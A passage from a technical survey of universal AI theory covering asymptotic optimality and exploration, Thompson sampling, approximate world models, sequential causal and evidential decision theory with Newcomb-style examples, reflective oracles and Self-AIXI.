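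In the opening example, after a failure at step 100, this agent still has a chance approaching 1/103 at each draw of acting as if action 1 already paid. It eventually tries again, which the Bayes-optimal agent never does. More generally, Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value tends to zero in every environment of a countable class. The true environment keeps some minimum probability, so the agent draws it repeatedly. Other environments can keep their probability only if they predict nearly the right percepts for the policies that the agent follows. If the agent draws such an environment ρ when the true environment is μ, then μ's best policy has nearly the same value in both environments, and so does ρ's best policy. Since ρ's best policy is at least as good as μ's in ρ, it is nearly as good as μ's in μ.

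The expected gap shrinks because serious mistakes become rare, but they may never stop. In an example by Leike and colleagues, the agent has to take the same action twice to test a hypothesis that it never rules out. Each time the agent draws this hypothesis, it takes the action a second time, even though turning back would already be better. With γ = 0.9, it then falls at least 0.045 short of the optimum, on a scale from 0 to 1.

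Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, had distinguished two standards. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent's value approaches the best possible value in every environment of the class. For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, only the average gap over time has to vanish. They showed that no computable agent meets either standard for all deterministic computable environments, and that no deterministic agent meets the strong one under any reasonable discounting. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, presented an agent, Inq, that meets the strong standard even in environments that involve chance, provided that it looks only a bounded distance ahead. Inq explores at random, with a higher probability when it expects to learn more about its environment by exploring.

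Two other agents, BayesExp and MERL, switch between earning reward and pure exploration. BayesExp explores when it expects to learn more than a threshold that falls over time, and MERL explores when some policy's value differs enough across the remaining environments. Sunehag and Hutter call both irrational even by the 2015 axioms. An agent that seeks the greatest uncertainty would investigate an option worth between 0 and 0.3 even when another is certain to give 0.9, which the optimistic agent never does. Thompson sampling also seems to satisfy the axioms, because each policy it picks is the best one under some hypothesis it considers plausible.

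But an agent that never takes an action it knows to be inferior can miss useful information that it could get for little loss of reward. *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, a 2017 summary by Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, acknowledges this weakness in both optimism and Thompson sampling, which Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári had pointed out that year. Suppose one of a thousand levers always gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing, while an extra lever gives no reward but displays the number of the good one. With γ = 0.99, pulling the extra lever first is worth 99 out of a possible 100. A Bayes-optimal agent that plans far enough ahead pulls it at once. The optimist acts on the best case, in which the first lever it tries is the good one and the value is 100. It therefore tries the levers one by one, needs about 500 pulls on average, and has an expected value of about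 10. Thompson sampling makes the same mistake. The strict axioms can thus lead to better exploration than the weak ones, if the agent can plan over its whole horizon.

Leike and colleagues describe a related case in which exploring isn't worthwhile. A familiar lever gives a reward of 0.95. Of 100 other levers, one gives 1 and the rest give nothing. Over 100 steps, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the familiar lever and gets 5 less reward than an agent that knows which lever is best. An agent using Thompson sampling searches for the best lever and gets about 50 less.

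### Optimal after a disaster

All these guarantees compare an agent with the best policy available from its current situation. An agent can therefore meet them by destroying its own prospects, as with the measure of skill in the 2011 paper. Sunehag and Hutter raise this objection themselves. They reply that no agent can guarantee a good outcome in every environment, as the heaven and hell example shows, so we should demand that an agent learn well from what happens and act rationally on what it has learned. The axioms cover the second demand by excluding choices that are bad under every hypothesis.

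This reply is only partial, because the axioms still permit an optimist to step off a cliff if one of its hypotheses puts treasure at the bottom. Sunehag and Hutter also suggest a combined agent that first rules out every action that would be disastrous in at least one environment on its list, then chooses optimistically among the rest. The limits on poor steps then apply to the remaining actions, but the best action may be among those ruled out. In the heaven and hell example, the agent would have to rule out both actions.

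Regret is a stricter measure because it compares the agent with the best policy from the beginning. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling's regret per step tends to zero if the environment is recoverable. In a recoverable environment, an agent that has behaved badly for a long time can still regain nearly the full value by switching to the best policy. This condition is severe when the discount factor is fixed. The agent looks no further ahead at step 1,000,000 than at step 1, so it has no more time to recover from its mistakes, and the value it loses while recovering must shrink to zero.

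Cohen and colleagues stated the objection formally and proved it. Their theorem applies to an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments, when its value in the true environment never comes close to the maximum. For any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent loses the ability to bring it about. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's word, "incapacitated".

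The main step in the proof is to show that the agent must keep trying every plan. Suppose it stopped testing some plan after 50 attempts, although the opportunity kept returning. Another computable environment behaves like the true one until the 51st attempt, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent would never make that attempt, so it would not be optimal in the other environment, contradicting the assumption that it is. It must therefore repeat every plan endlessly, including any plan with at least a 1% chance of destroying it. If the chance is 1% per attempt, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers plans that the agent has the opportunity to try in a positive share of all steps.

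The theorem applies to Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq. It doesn't apply to an optimistic agent with a short list of environments, because that agent tests only plans that look best in some environment on its list, but the agent's guarantee is also limited to that list. Given the theorem, Cohen and colleagues think that AIXI's tendency to stop exploring "seems like reasonable behavior".

The proposed agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee asks the mentor to act when it expects to learn enough from the result. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks tends to zero. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, and the exploration is only as safe as the mentor's choices.

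### Acting on an imperfect model

The agents so far compute their mixtures exactly. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studies agents that plan with a learned approximation ρ instead. ρ learns from episodes of fixed length in which some training policy chooses the actions. Its error η is how many more bits it loses per episode than exact Bayesian prediction, on average over the mixture. Training on prediction reduces η. But a small η only shows that ρ is accurate on histories the training policy is likely to produce, and the agent may produce different ones.

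Let κ be the largest factor by which the agent's policy makes any history and action more likely than the training policy did. If the true environment has weight w in the mixture, the expected squared prediction errors over an episode add up to at most

2 ln 2 · (log₂(1/w) + κη/w).

The first term is the usual one for learning which environment the agent is in. The second comes from the approximation, and it multiplies the rarity of the environment by the rarity of the actions. With w = 1/1,024 and η = 0.001, the bound is about 15 if the agent acts as in training (κ = 1) and about 156 if κ = 100.

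The two kinds of rarity don't always multiply. Suwandi shows that the factor 1/w affects a prediction only to the extent that earlier percepts have identified the environment. If all environments look alike until the last prediction, the factor disappears. But if percepts identify the environment at any earlier point, even after the rare action, both kinds of rarity can still affect later predictions. The factor can't be removed in the worst case, because within a single universal mixture, infinitely many computable environments have an error of at least a constant times κη/w for some approximation with training error η. Each of these environments begins with a long, irregular string of percepts that identifies it. The agent then takes an action that was rare in training, and ρ predicts fair coin flips when the environment produces only zeros. Computable approximations have the same problem.

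For decisions, what matters is the value of a policy. If an episode's return lies between 0 and 1, the value under ρ differs from the value under the exact mixture by at most

δ + √(½ ln 2 · cη),

where δ is the probability that the agent enters a branch that its policy makes more than c times as likely as training did. For η = 0.001, c = 10 and δ = 0.02, this is about 0.08. Suwandi proves that neither term can be dropped. The bound is still informative when the agent sometimes does things that never occurred in training, as long as it does them rarely.

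A planner tends to do exactly such things. In one of Suwandi's examples, an agent makes 20 choices between 0 and 1 and then receives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, unless it chose 0 every time, in which case the probability is 1/4. The model is right about every sequence except the all-zero one, for which it predicts 3/4. Random training episodes reach that sequence about once in a million, so η is less than a millionth of a bit. Yet the planner picks it because its predicted value is highest, and gets 1/4 less expected reward than any other sequence would give. An optimist that revises its hypotheses would repeat such an error only until it had enough evidence to drop the hypothesis. Suwandi's model stays fixed, so the agent would repeat the error in every episode.

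The reverse error keeps an agent from exploring. Suppose a safe action succeeds with probability 0.5 and an unfamiliar one with probability 0.9, but training contained only the safe action and the model estimates the unfamiliar one's chance of success at 0.1. Then η is 0 and the agent chooses the safe action. Its chance of success is 0.4 lower each time than it could be, and it gets no sign that anything is wrong.

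Suwandi also applies the bound to agents that hand control to a mentor when their expected value falls below a threshold, as in *Golden Handcuffs*. If returns range from −L to 1, the error in the value grows by a factor of L + 1. With L = 9 and a bound of 0.02 for returns between 0 and 1, the estimate may be off by 0.2, so the agent should ask for help whenever its estimate is less than 0.2 above the threshold. With this margin, the agent always asks for help when an exact agent would, but its other actions aren't necessarily safe. In Suwandi's counterexample, the exact and the approximate agent both decide to act alone, but a tiny error makes the approximate agent choose a different action, which fails in an environment where the exact agent's action succeeds.

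The value bounds compare the approximate agent with the best policy under the mixture, and that policy may stop exploring too soon. If it does, a nearly perfect model only ensures that the agent does about as badly as that policy. Suwandi suggests combining the bounds with the theorem on Thompson sampling, which would give a guarantee about the true environment, but nobody has yet done so.

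## Actions as evidence: causal and evidential theories made sequential, since 2015

The agents in the previous sections learn about the world only from percepts. Their actions affect what happens next but give them no evidence about the current state of the world. This is part of the dualistic model, in which the agent is separate from the environment and affects it only through its actions. The model suits a chess program, but it fails when a hidden state influences both the agent's action and its percept, as the worn sensor did for the robot in the kitchen. Such a robot needs a rule for whether to use its own choice as evidence about the sensor.

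Philosophers have argued about such decision rules since 1969, mostly as they apply to single choices. In 2015, Everitt and colleagues extended the two main rules, causal and evidential decision theory, to agents that make a sequence of choices.

### Conditioning and intervening

In the one-step case, the hidden state s has probability P(s), the agent takes action a with probability P(a | s), and percept e follows with probability P(e | s, a). An evidential agent conditions on its action when it predicts the percept:

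P(e | a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · P(e | s, a)

A causal agent imagines instead that something outside the model sets the action, which cuts the link from the hidden state to the action. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes such an intervention as do(a):

P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(s) · P(e | s, a)

The evidential and causal agents differ only in their belief about the hidden state, which is P(s | a) for the evidential agent and P(s) for the causal one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a difference between auspicious actions, which are good news about the world, and efficacious ones, which improve it.

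The best-known case in which the rules disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box. Otherwise it left the box empty. In the toxoplasmosis problem, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and makes them ill. The agent has to decide whether to pet a kitten, knowing that petting it is pleasant and can't cause an infection.

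Everitt and colleagues give the predictor an error rate of 0.01 and the opaque box an equal prior chance of being full or empty. In the kitten problem, half of all agents have the parasite. Infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. Petting is worth 1 and the illness −10.

| Problem | Action | Evidential value | Causal value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
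| Newcomb | Take one box | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Newcomb | Take both boxes | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Toxoplasmosis | Pet the kitten | −7 | −4 |
| Toxoplasmosis | Leave it alone | −2 | −5 |

For the evidential agent, taking one box means a 99% chance that it is full, and petting the kitten means an 80% chance of being infected. The causal agent keeps both chances at 50% whatever it does. (The paper's calculation for one step prints 500,500 for taking both boxes, but its terms add up to 501,000.)

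Such problems can arise even when the predictor is often wrong. With these sums of money, an evidential agent takes one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues mention employers who judge whether an employee is trustworthy and parents who guess what a child intends. A predictor that can read an AI system's source code could be much more accurate.

### Three values for a sequence of actions

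In the sequential version, the hidden state influences every action and every percept, and each action and percept influences everything after it. The agent has a model μ of all this, including the probabilities of its own future actions. The model must give every action some positive probability, because an agent can't condition on an action it considers impossible. The agent lives for a fixed number of steps, and its value follows the usual recursion:

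V(π, ha) = Σₑ Pr(e) · [r + γ · V(π, hae)], with γ = 1.

The value after the last step is 0. The agents differ in what they use for Pr(e):

| Agent | Probability of the next percept | Expansion over the hidden state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action-evidential | μ(e given h, a) | Σₛ μ(s given h, a) · μ(e given s, h, a) |
| Policy-evidential | μ(e given h, a, π) | Σₛ μ(s given h, a, π) · μ(e given s, h, a, π) |
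| Causal | μ(e given h, do(a)) | Σₛ μ(s given h) · μ(e given s, h, a) |

The action-evidential agent uses its next action as evidence. The policy-evidential agent also uses everything it plans to do afterwards, by conditioning on its later actions agreeing with the policy π until the end of its life. The two agents are identical when only one step remains.

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that intervenes on its whole policy assigns the next percept the same probability as the causal agent does, so it is not a distinct fourth agent. For a fixed hidden state, the probability of a sequence of percepts is a product with one factor per step. Summing over everything that could happen after the next percept turns all the later factors into 1, so the later interventions don't affect that percept's probability. They can't cause an earlier percept, and they aren't evidence about it either,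 because they cut the link from the hidden state to the actions.

This result covers only the next percept. At the step after that, the previous action has become part of the history, which all three agents treat as evidence. Suppose, in an example that is not in the paper, that the agent chooses whether to pet the kitten at step 1 and the illness appears only at step 2. When the causal agent considers what would follow at step 2 if it petted the kitten, it conditions on having done so and expects to be infected with probability 0.8. By its formula, petting is worth 1 − 8 = −7 and not petting is worth −2, so the one-step delay reverses its decision and it leaves the kitten alone, as an evidential agent would.

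The problem does not appear in any of the paper's sequential examples, because the first action in each is equally likely in every hidden state. It can be fixed by treating all the planned actions as interventions, so that only percepts change the belief about the hidden state. Petting is then worth 1 − 5 = −4 and not petting −5, as in the one-step problem. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe the causal theory as treating planned actions this way.

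### Looking into the box

In a longer version of Newcomb's problem, the agent may look into the opaque box before it chooses. Looking costs nothing. There are six policies:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
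| Look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, take one box only if it is empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, take one box only if it is full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |

The policy-evidential agent gives two policies the top value of 990,000. One is to look and then take one box whatever it sees, since planning to do this is evidence that it will see a full box. But it would not carry out this plan, because once it has looked, the contents are certain and its last action gives no further evidence about them. If it sees the million, taking both boxes is worth 1,001,000 and taking one is worth 1,000,000. If it sees an empty box, taking both is worth 1,000 and taking one is worth nothing.

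Everitt and colleagues therefore require a policy to be time consistent, meaning that its action at every history must have the highest value there. This rules out the policy of looking and then taking one box. An evidential agent of either kind foresees that it would take both boxes after looking, so it chooses not to look.

The earlier argument that an agent never has a reason to depart from the best whole policy assumed that changing what the agent plans to do after some history doesn't change the probability of reaching that history. The argument fails for the policy-evidential agent, because planning to take both boxes after seeing a full box makes a full box less likely.

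It is odd for a theory of rational choice to recommend refusing to look. The free percept in the lever example was worth having, but here the action-evidential agent would pay up to 489,000 to avoid one. The causal agent is indifferent to looking because it takes both boxes whether or not it looks.

The causal agent also has an awkward trait, which is that it will pay to commit itself to taking one box if it can do so before the predictor makes its prediction. Suppose a contract costs $300,000 and obliges the agent to pay $2,000 if it later takes both boxes. In the model, signing ensures that the predictor expects one box and fills it. Signing and then taking one box is therefore worth $1,000,000 − $300,000 = $700,000 to all three agents. The evidential agents already take one box without the contract and expect $990,000, so they refuse to sign. The causal agent signs because it expects only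 $501,000 without the contract.

### The kitten and the doctor

The two evidential agents do choose differently in a sequential toxoplasmosis problem. At the first step, the agent can see a doctor, who cures any infection for a fee of 4. An agent that doesn't go always meets a kitten if it is healthy. If it is infected, it meets a kitten with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill at once. The other numbers are as before.

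Both evidential agents would refuse to pet the kitten, so each has to compare the doctor with skipping the doctor and not petting. For the action-evidential agent, skipping the doctor says nothing about the parasite. It expects to fall ill at once with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If it meets a kitten and leaves it alone, its chance of being infected falls to 1/21. Skipping is therefore worth

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.3,

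and the agent goes to the doctor for −4.

The policy-evidential agent counts its plan to refuse a kitten as evidence from the beginning, although it may never meet one. This lowers its probability of falling ill at once from 0.4 to 10/31, and skipping is worth

10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21) ≈ −3.5.

It stays at home. (The appendix once prints 20/31 instead of 10/31, which can't be right, since the probability of meeting a kitten is 21/31 and the two must add up to 1. The final calculation uses the correct figure.)

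The causal agent would pet a kitten if it met one. If it skips the doctor, it loses 5 on average from the illness and gains 0.6 from petting, for a total of −4.4, so it also goes to the doctor.

The policy-evidential result depends on probabilities that ought to be irrelevant. An agent that falls ill at once still has a second action to take, although that action no longer affects anything. The model gives each option for it a probability of 1/2, so conditioning on any policy discards half of the histories in which the agent falls ill at once. If the planned option had a probability of 0.9 instead, skipping the doctor would be worth about −4.9, and the agent would see the doctor. Worse, the agent could plan to take the other option, whose probability would be 0.1, and it would then value skipping at about −1.3.

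Everitt and colleagues consider a similar worry, that an agent might plan to do something improbable whenever it rains, to make rain less likely. They answer that most such plans aren't time consistent, because the improbable action usually wouldn't be the best one once it rained. This answer doesn't help here, since both options are equally good for an agent that is already ill.

### Which agents win?

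Everitt and colleagues judge the theories by "whether you win", meaning whether the agent gets the most utility. They count taking one box and petting the kitten as winning. The causal agent takes both boxes and the evidential agents don't pet the kitten, so Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

Many philosophers reject the first half of this verdict. In a 2009 survey that the paper cites, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. The usual defence of taking both is dominance: it yields $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque box. According to Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Poor one-boxers*, people who take both boxes are poorer because they are offered worse options. If the opaque box holds either $100 or nothing and the other box holds $10, people who take one box mostly choose between $100 and $110, while people who take both mostly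 choose between $0 and $10. In either case, taking both yields $10 more.

The test of winning is less simple than it sounds, because there are two ways to compare outcomes:

| Problem | Average results of people who act differently | Same person, hidden state held fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb | One box 990,000, both boxes 11,000 | Taking both adds 1,000 |
| Toxoplasmosis | Not petting −2, petting −7 | Petting adds 1 |

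An evidential agent passes in both problems if the test uses the first comparison, and a causal agent passes in both if it uses the second. Everitt and colleagues use the first comparison for Newcomb's problem and the second for the kitten problem, so they need a reason to treat the problems differently.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis points out that the first comparison can't count against an evidential agent. If a predictor convincingly announces a reward for a choice that was irrational by evidential standards, making that choice becomes good news, and so rational by those standards. Evidential value is roughly the average result for people who take an action, so using that average as the test decides the question in advance.

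A better reason for treating the problems differently is that the prediction depends on how the agent makes decisions, whereas the parasite infection does not. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) makes this precise by giving the agent's decision rule its own node in the causal graph, with one arrow to the action and another to the prediction. An agent that intervenes on its rule also changes the prediction, so it takes one box. The intervention would not change the infection, so the same agent would pet the kitten and thus pass both of Everitt and colleagues' tests.

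This also limits the earlier result that intervening on an action is equivalent to intervening on a whole policy. That result holds because the 2015 graph has no node for the policy, and intervening on a policy there means intervening on each of its actions.

Choosing a rule is not enough if the agent has already seen the boxes. MacDermott and colleagues discuss a version in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second one if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. Causal and evidential agents both take everything they see. The predictor foresees this, so they usually find the second box empty and average $11,000. An agent that could bind itself beforehand to leave the $1,000 whenever it saw the million would average $990,010.

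To get this result without a binding promise, the agent must evaluate its rule as if it had not yet seen the boxes, which is called updatelessness. It then acts much as it would under the policy-evidential plan of looking and taking one box, which the time-consistency requirement excluded. An agent that sees $1,001,000 therefore deliberately leaves $1,000 behind. Whether this is rational depends on whether one judges the choice or the rule behind it, and one can't decide which to judge from the agent's winnings.

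The transparent version also supports Greene's objection, in *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), that the money evidential agents win in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate evidential theory, because their success doesn't generalise. Defenders of taking both boxes also disagree with one another. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells argue that the causal version of the dominance principle is false, and defend taking both boxes by connecting rationality with the option that is actually best.

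### What belongs in the hidden state

The causal agent's decision depends on which uncertainty the modeller puts in the hidden state. In the model of Newcomb's problem above, the hidden state is the content of the box. Another model has only one possible hidden state, and chance decides what the box contains after the agent has acted. The box is full with probability 0.99 if the agent takes one box and 0.01 if it takes both. Both models assign the same probability to every sequence of actions and percepts.

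The evidential agents act the same way in both models because their values depend only on those probabilities, but the causal agent acts differently. When there is only one hidden state, μ(s | h) and μ(s | h, a) are both 1, so the causal and action-evidential formulas coincide. The causal agent then values taking one box at 990,000 and does so. The same change to the kitten problem would make it leave the kitten alone.

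A record of what agents did and what they received can't show which model is right. MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment that could, in principle. A researcher would find many similar agents facing the same problem, assign each an action at random in a way the predictor can't foresee, and record the results. In Newcomb's problem, the box would then be full equally often whichever action was assigned, which supports the first model. An evidential agent needs no experiment, since it can learn all its probabilities by observation.

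A modeller often knows the order of events. If the predictor filled the box yesterday, for example, today's action can't have caused its contents. An agent with a universal prior has no modeller to supply this knowledge, and Everitt and colleagues leave open whether any general principle could replace it.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies an agent called joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's universal prior to actions and percepts together, as if one program had produced the whole history. Programs that predicted the agent's actions well gain weight in its predictions of percepts. Joint AIXI is therefore a form of action-evidential agent, unlike ordinary AIXI, which never counts an action as evidence.

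The change makes learning harder. Suppose the percept is always a copy of the latest action. Ordinary AIXI learns this whatever actions it takes, because the environment has a short program. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, all of them uncomputable, joint AIXI's predictions keep falling short of certainty. If the agent rescales its probabilities to sum to 1 at each step, as Solomonoff proposed, it learns every deterministic computable environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. It is not known whether this result extends to environments with chance, or whether joint AIXI would ever choose the sequences that cause the failure.

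Meulemans and colleagues nevertheless chose the action-evidential rule for their theory of agents that model themselves as part of the world. They chose it because it lets similar agents cooperate where causal agents would not, and because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and one can't easily intervene in them. They set the policy-evidential rule aside because they found it hard to formalise in their setting.

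### Causal beliefs from preferences

While the 2011 axioms leave open whether an agent's probabilities are evidential or causal, other theorems derive causal beliefs from the agent's choices. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) derives them from preferences between interventions. In its model, the world consists of variables. Outside factors set some of them, and equations that connect the variables set the others. A basic action gives one or more of the variables set by equations a chosen value. More complex actions have the form "if φ then A, else B", where φ is a statement about the variables.

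The main idea is to infer causal beliefs from indifference. Suppose a healthy person doesn't mind whether she just pets the kitten or pets it while somebody also sets her infection to "absent". She apparently believes that petting would leave her healthy anyway. If she dislikes being infected, this is the only possible explanation. If she didn't care about infection, she would be indifferent whatever she believed about petting, so her belief couldn't be inferred from her choices.

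Apart from being able to rank all actions consistently, the agent must satisfy five axioms:

1. Cancellation: take two lists of n actions that, in every situation, carry out the same basic interventions equally often. If each of the first n − 1 actions in one list is at least as good as its counterpart in the other, then the last action in the other list is at least as good as its counterpart.
2. Model uniqueness: once the outside factors are fixed, the agent considers only one state of the world possible.
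3. Definiteness: after any intervention, every other variable has some value.
4. Centeredness: setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else.
5. Recursivity: there are no circles in which variables affect each other.

Halpern and Piermont prove that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of equations, some probability distribution over the outside factors and some utility function. If the agent's preferences always single out one value in the third axiom, the equations are unique for all outside factors that matter to it.

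The probabilities are much less certain, because utility here may depend on the outside factors as well as on everything else. Halving the probability of some outside factors, doubling every utility that goes with them, and rescaling would not change any preference. The 2011 theorem avoids this problem by taking the rewards as given. It identifies the agent's probabilities but not its causal beliefs, whereas Halpern and Piermont's theorem does the reverse.

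The theorem also can't settle the dispute about Newcomb's problem, because it assumes from the start that every action is an intervention. If someone refuses to pet the kitten, that one choice doesn't show whether they take petting as evidence of infection or believe that it causes infection.

*Causality* (Schenone 2018) instead gives axioms, in a framework like Savage's, under which an agent's preferences correspond to a unique causal graph. Halpern and Piermont's proof builds on *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern 2021), which uses no equations. In its theory, an action such as "set the minimum wage to $15" takes the agent to the closest possible world in which the wage is $15. Among other things, the theorem derives which world counts as closest from the agent's preferences.

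All this concerns a single step. In "if φ then A", the agent checks φ before it intervenes. The policy of pulling lever A and switching if the reward is 0 doesn't fit this form, because the agent checks the reward only after the first pull, which determines that reward.

*Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2023) extends the closest-world theorem to sequences of any finite length. The states in the proof are trees that specify where each action would lead from every point, including points the agent never reaches. With two true-or-false facts and two steps, there are already about 32 million such trees. The proof gives all trees of the same depth equal probability and represents everything specific to the agent in the utilities, so these probabilities don't represent the agent's beliefs. Bjorndahl and Halpern consider the cancellation axiom powerful but not very intuitive,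 and would like to replace it with simpler axioms.

Halpern and Piermont's account does not yet include a sequential theorem for equations. They expect it to look quite different, because two variables can be set in either order with the same result. In a closest-world model the order can matter, since the first step may change which worlds are close. An agent that uses equations would therefore keep its preferences between basic interventions as it carried them out in sequence, while the preferences of an agent that reasons about closest worlds might change partway through.

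## Universal agents that predict themselves and each other, since 2015

AIXI considers every environment that a program can simulate, but no program can compute AIXI's own choices, so none of these environments contains a second AIXI. If two AIXI agents play a game against each other, each gives zero prior weight to the environment it is in, and the theorem that its predictions converge does not apply.

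### A grain of truth

The difficulty predates AIXI. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who each start with a prior over the others' policies, update it as they play, and always choose the best response. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change policy, if each prior gives positive weight to the policies the others actually follow. This condition is called a grain of truth. The theorem covers repeated games in which all players see every move and know their own payoffs.

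The condition is hard to meet because the players' priors determine their policies. In the game of matching pennies, Ann wins if the two coins match and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose each thinks the other always plays heads or always plays tails, and considers heads a little more likely, so Ann opens with heads and Bob with tails. Ann now expects Bob to play tails forever, so she switches to tails, which Bob had thought impossible.

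Suppose we repair Bob's prior by adding Ann's actual policy, "heads first, then whatever Bob played first". If Bob gives it enough weight, he expects tails in the second round and plays heads, which Ann had thought impossible. Repairing her prior changes her policy, so Bob's prior needs repair again. Meulemans and colleagues describe a solution as a fixed point, a class of hypotheses that contains the optimal agents defined over it. The class should also contain every computable environment and as little else as possible.

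### Reflective oracles

A standard way to reason about uncomputable things is to give programs an oracle. A halting oracle can't determine whether programs that use it halt. That takes a stronger oracle, and programs that use that one require a stronger one still. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this hierarchy with what they called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that use the oracle itself.

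Each question to the oracle is whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number p. For each program and input there is a number q, and the oracle answers yes if p is below q and no if p is above q. If p equals q, the oracle may answer at random. If the program is certain to produce an output, q is the probability that it outputs 1. If the program might run forever, q can have a range of possible values. For example, if a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, q can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. Ten questions are enough to find q to within a thousandth, because each question can halve the interval that contains q.

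The random answers prevent a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always returns yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always returns no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the only case in which a random answer is allowed. If the threshold in the query is 0.7 instead, the oracle must return yes with probability 0.3.

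Ann and Bob can use the same oracle. Ann asks whether Bob plays heads with probability greater than 1/2 and plays heads if the answer is yes. Bob asks the same about Ann and plays tails if the answer is yes. If Bob favoured heads, Ann would always play heads, so Bob would always play tails, a contradiction. Favouring tails leads to a similar contradiction. The only consistent answers make both of them play heads half the time, which is the Nash equilibrium of the game.

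Fallenstein, Taylor and Nate Soares then defined a reflective version of AIXI, whose environment class consists of the environments that a program with a reflective oracle can simulate. Such a program can also run the agent, so the class includes environments that contain other reflective AIXIs. The agents may have different priors, as long as they consult the same oracle.

The larger class also makes the agent easier to compute. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Wyeth and Hutter point out that reflective AIXI can therefore run as a randomised program whose choices improve the longer it computes. Nobody has shown this for exact AIXI, which must tell exact ties between actions from near ties. Reflective AIXI doesn't have to make this distinction. Suppose two actions have values v and w between 0 and 1. A program can output 1 with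 probability (1 + v − w)/2, and the agent can ask the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. If the values are equal, the answer may be random, but then both actions are equally good.

An agent with a grain of truth predicts correctly along the path it takes, but it may still be wrong about paths it never tries. In repeated games with known payoffs, this does little harm. If the agent also has to learn the payoffs, it can believe that any departure from its present policy leads to disaster, as an agent with a dogmatic prior does. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any combination of deterministic policies, however poor, is stable under some beliefs that experience never contradicts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by changing the decision rule to Thompson sampling. Agents that use it over a limit computable class with a grain of truth approach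 a Nash equilibrium in any computable environment they share, even if they don't know the environment at the start.

### Self-AIXI

Reflective AIXI predicts other agents but plans its own actions all the way to the horizon. In 2023, Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a design that needs less computation because it predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. It has one mixture over environments, which it updates on percepts, and another over policies it might be following, which it updates on its own actions. At each step it calculates the value of every available action, assuming it will then behave as the policy mixture predicts, and takes the action with the highest value.

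In an invented example, the agent can either take a safe reward of 0.3 or start a task that gives a reward of 1 after two correct actions in a row and nothing after a mistake. The agent knows these rules, but its self-model gives each correct action a probability of 1/2. It therefore values starting the task at 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25 and takes the safe reward. If it had started, it would have chosen correctly both times and received 1, because the correct action has the higher value at each step.

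If somebody now starts the task for the agent once, it makes both correct choices. If it began with a uniform belief about how often it chooses correctly at each step, its estimated probability of doing so rises from 1/2 to 2/3 at both steps. Starting is now worth 4/9, or about 0.44, so the agent starts the task itself from then on. In favourable cases, planning one step ahead turns into planning far ahead in this way. Once the self-model has learned that the agent picks the best next action, its value estimates already include one step of planning, and the agent's next choice adds another.

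Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's under certain assumptions. One assumption is that Self-AIXI's mixture over policies gives positive weight to the policy that results from using that mixture, a condition called having a grain of truth about itself. They did not show that such a mixture exists. According to Meulemans and colleagues, reflective oracles provide one, and Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor reached a similar result at about the same time.

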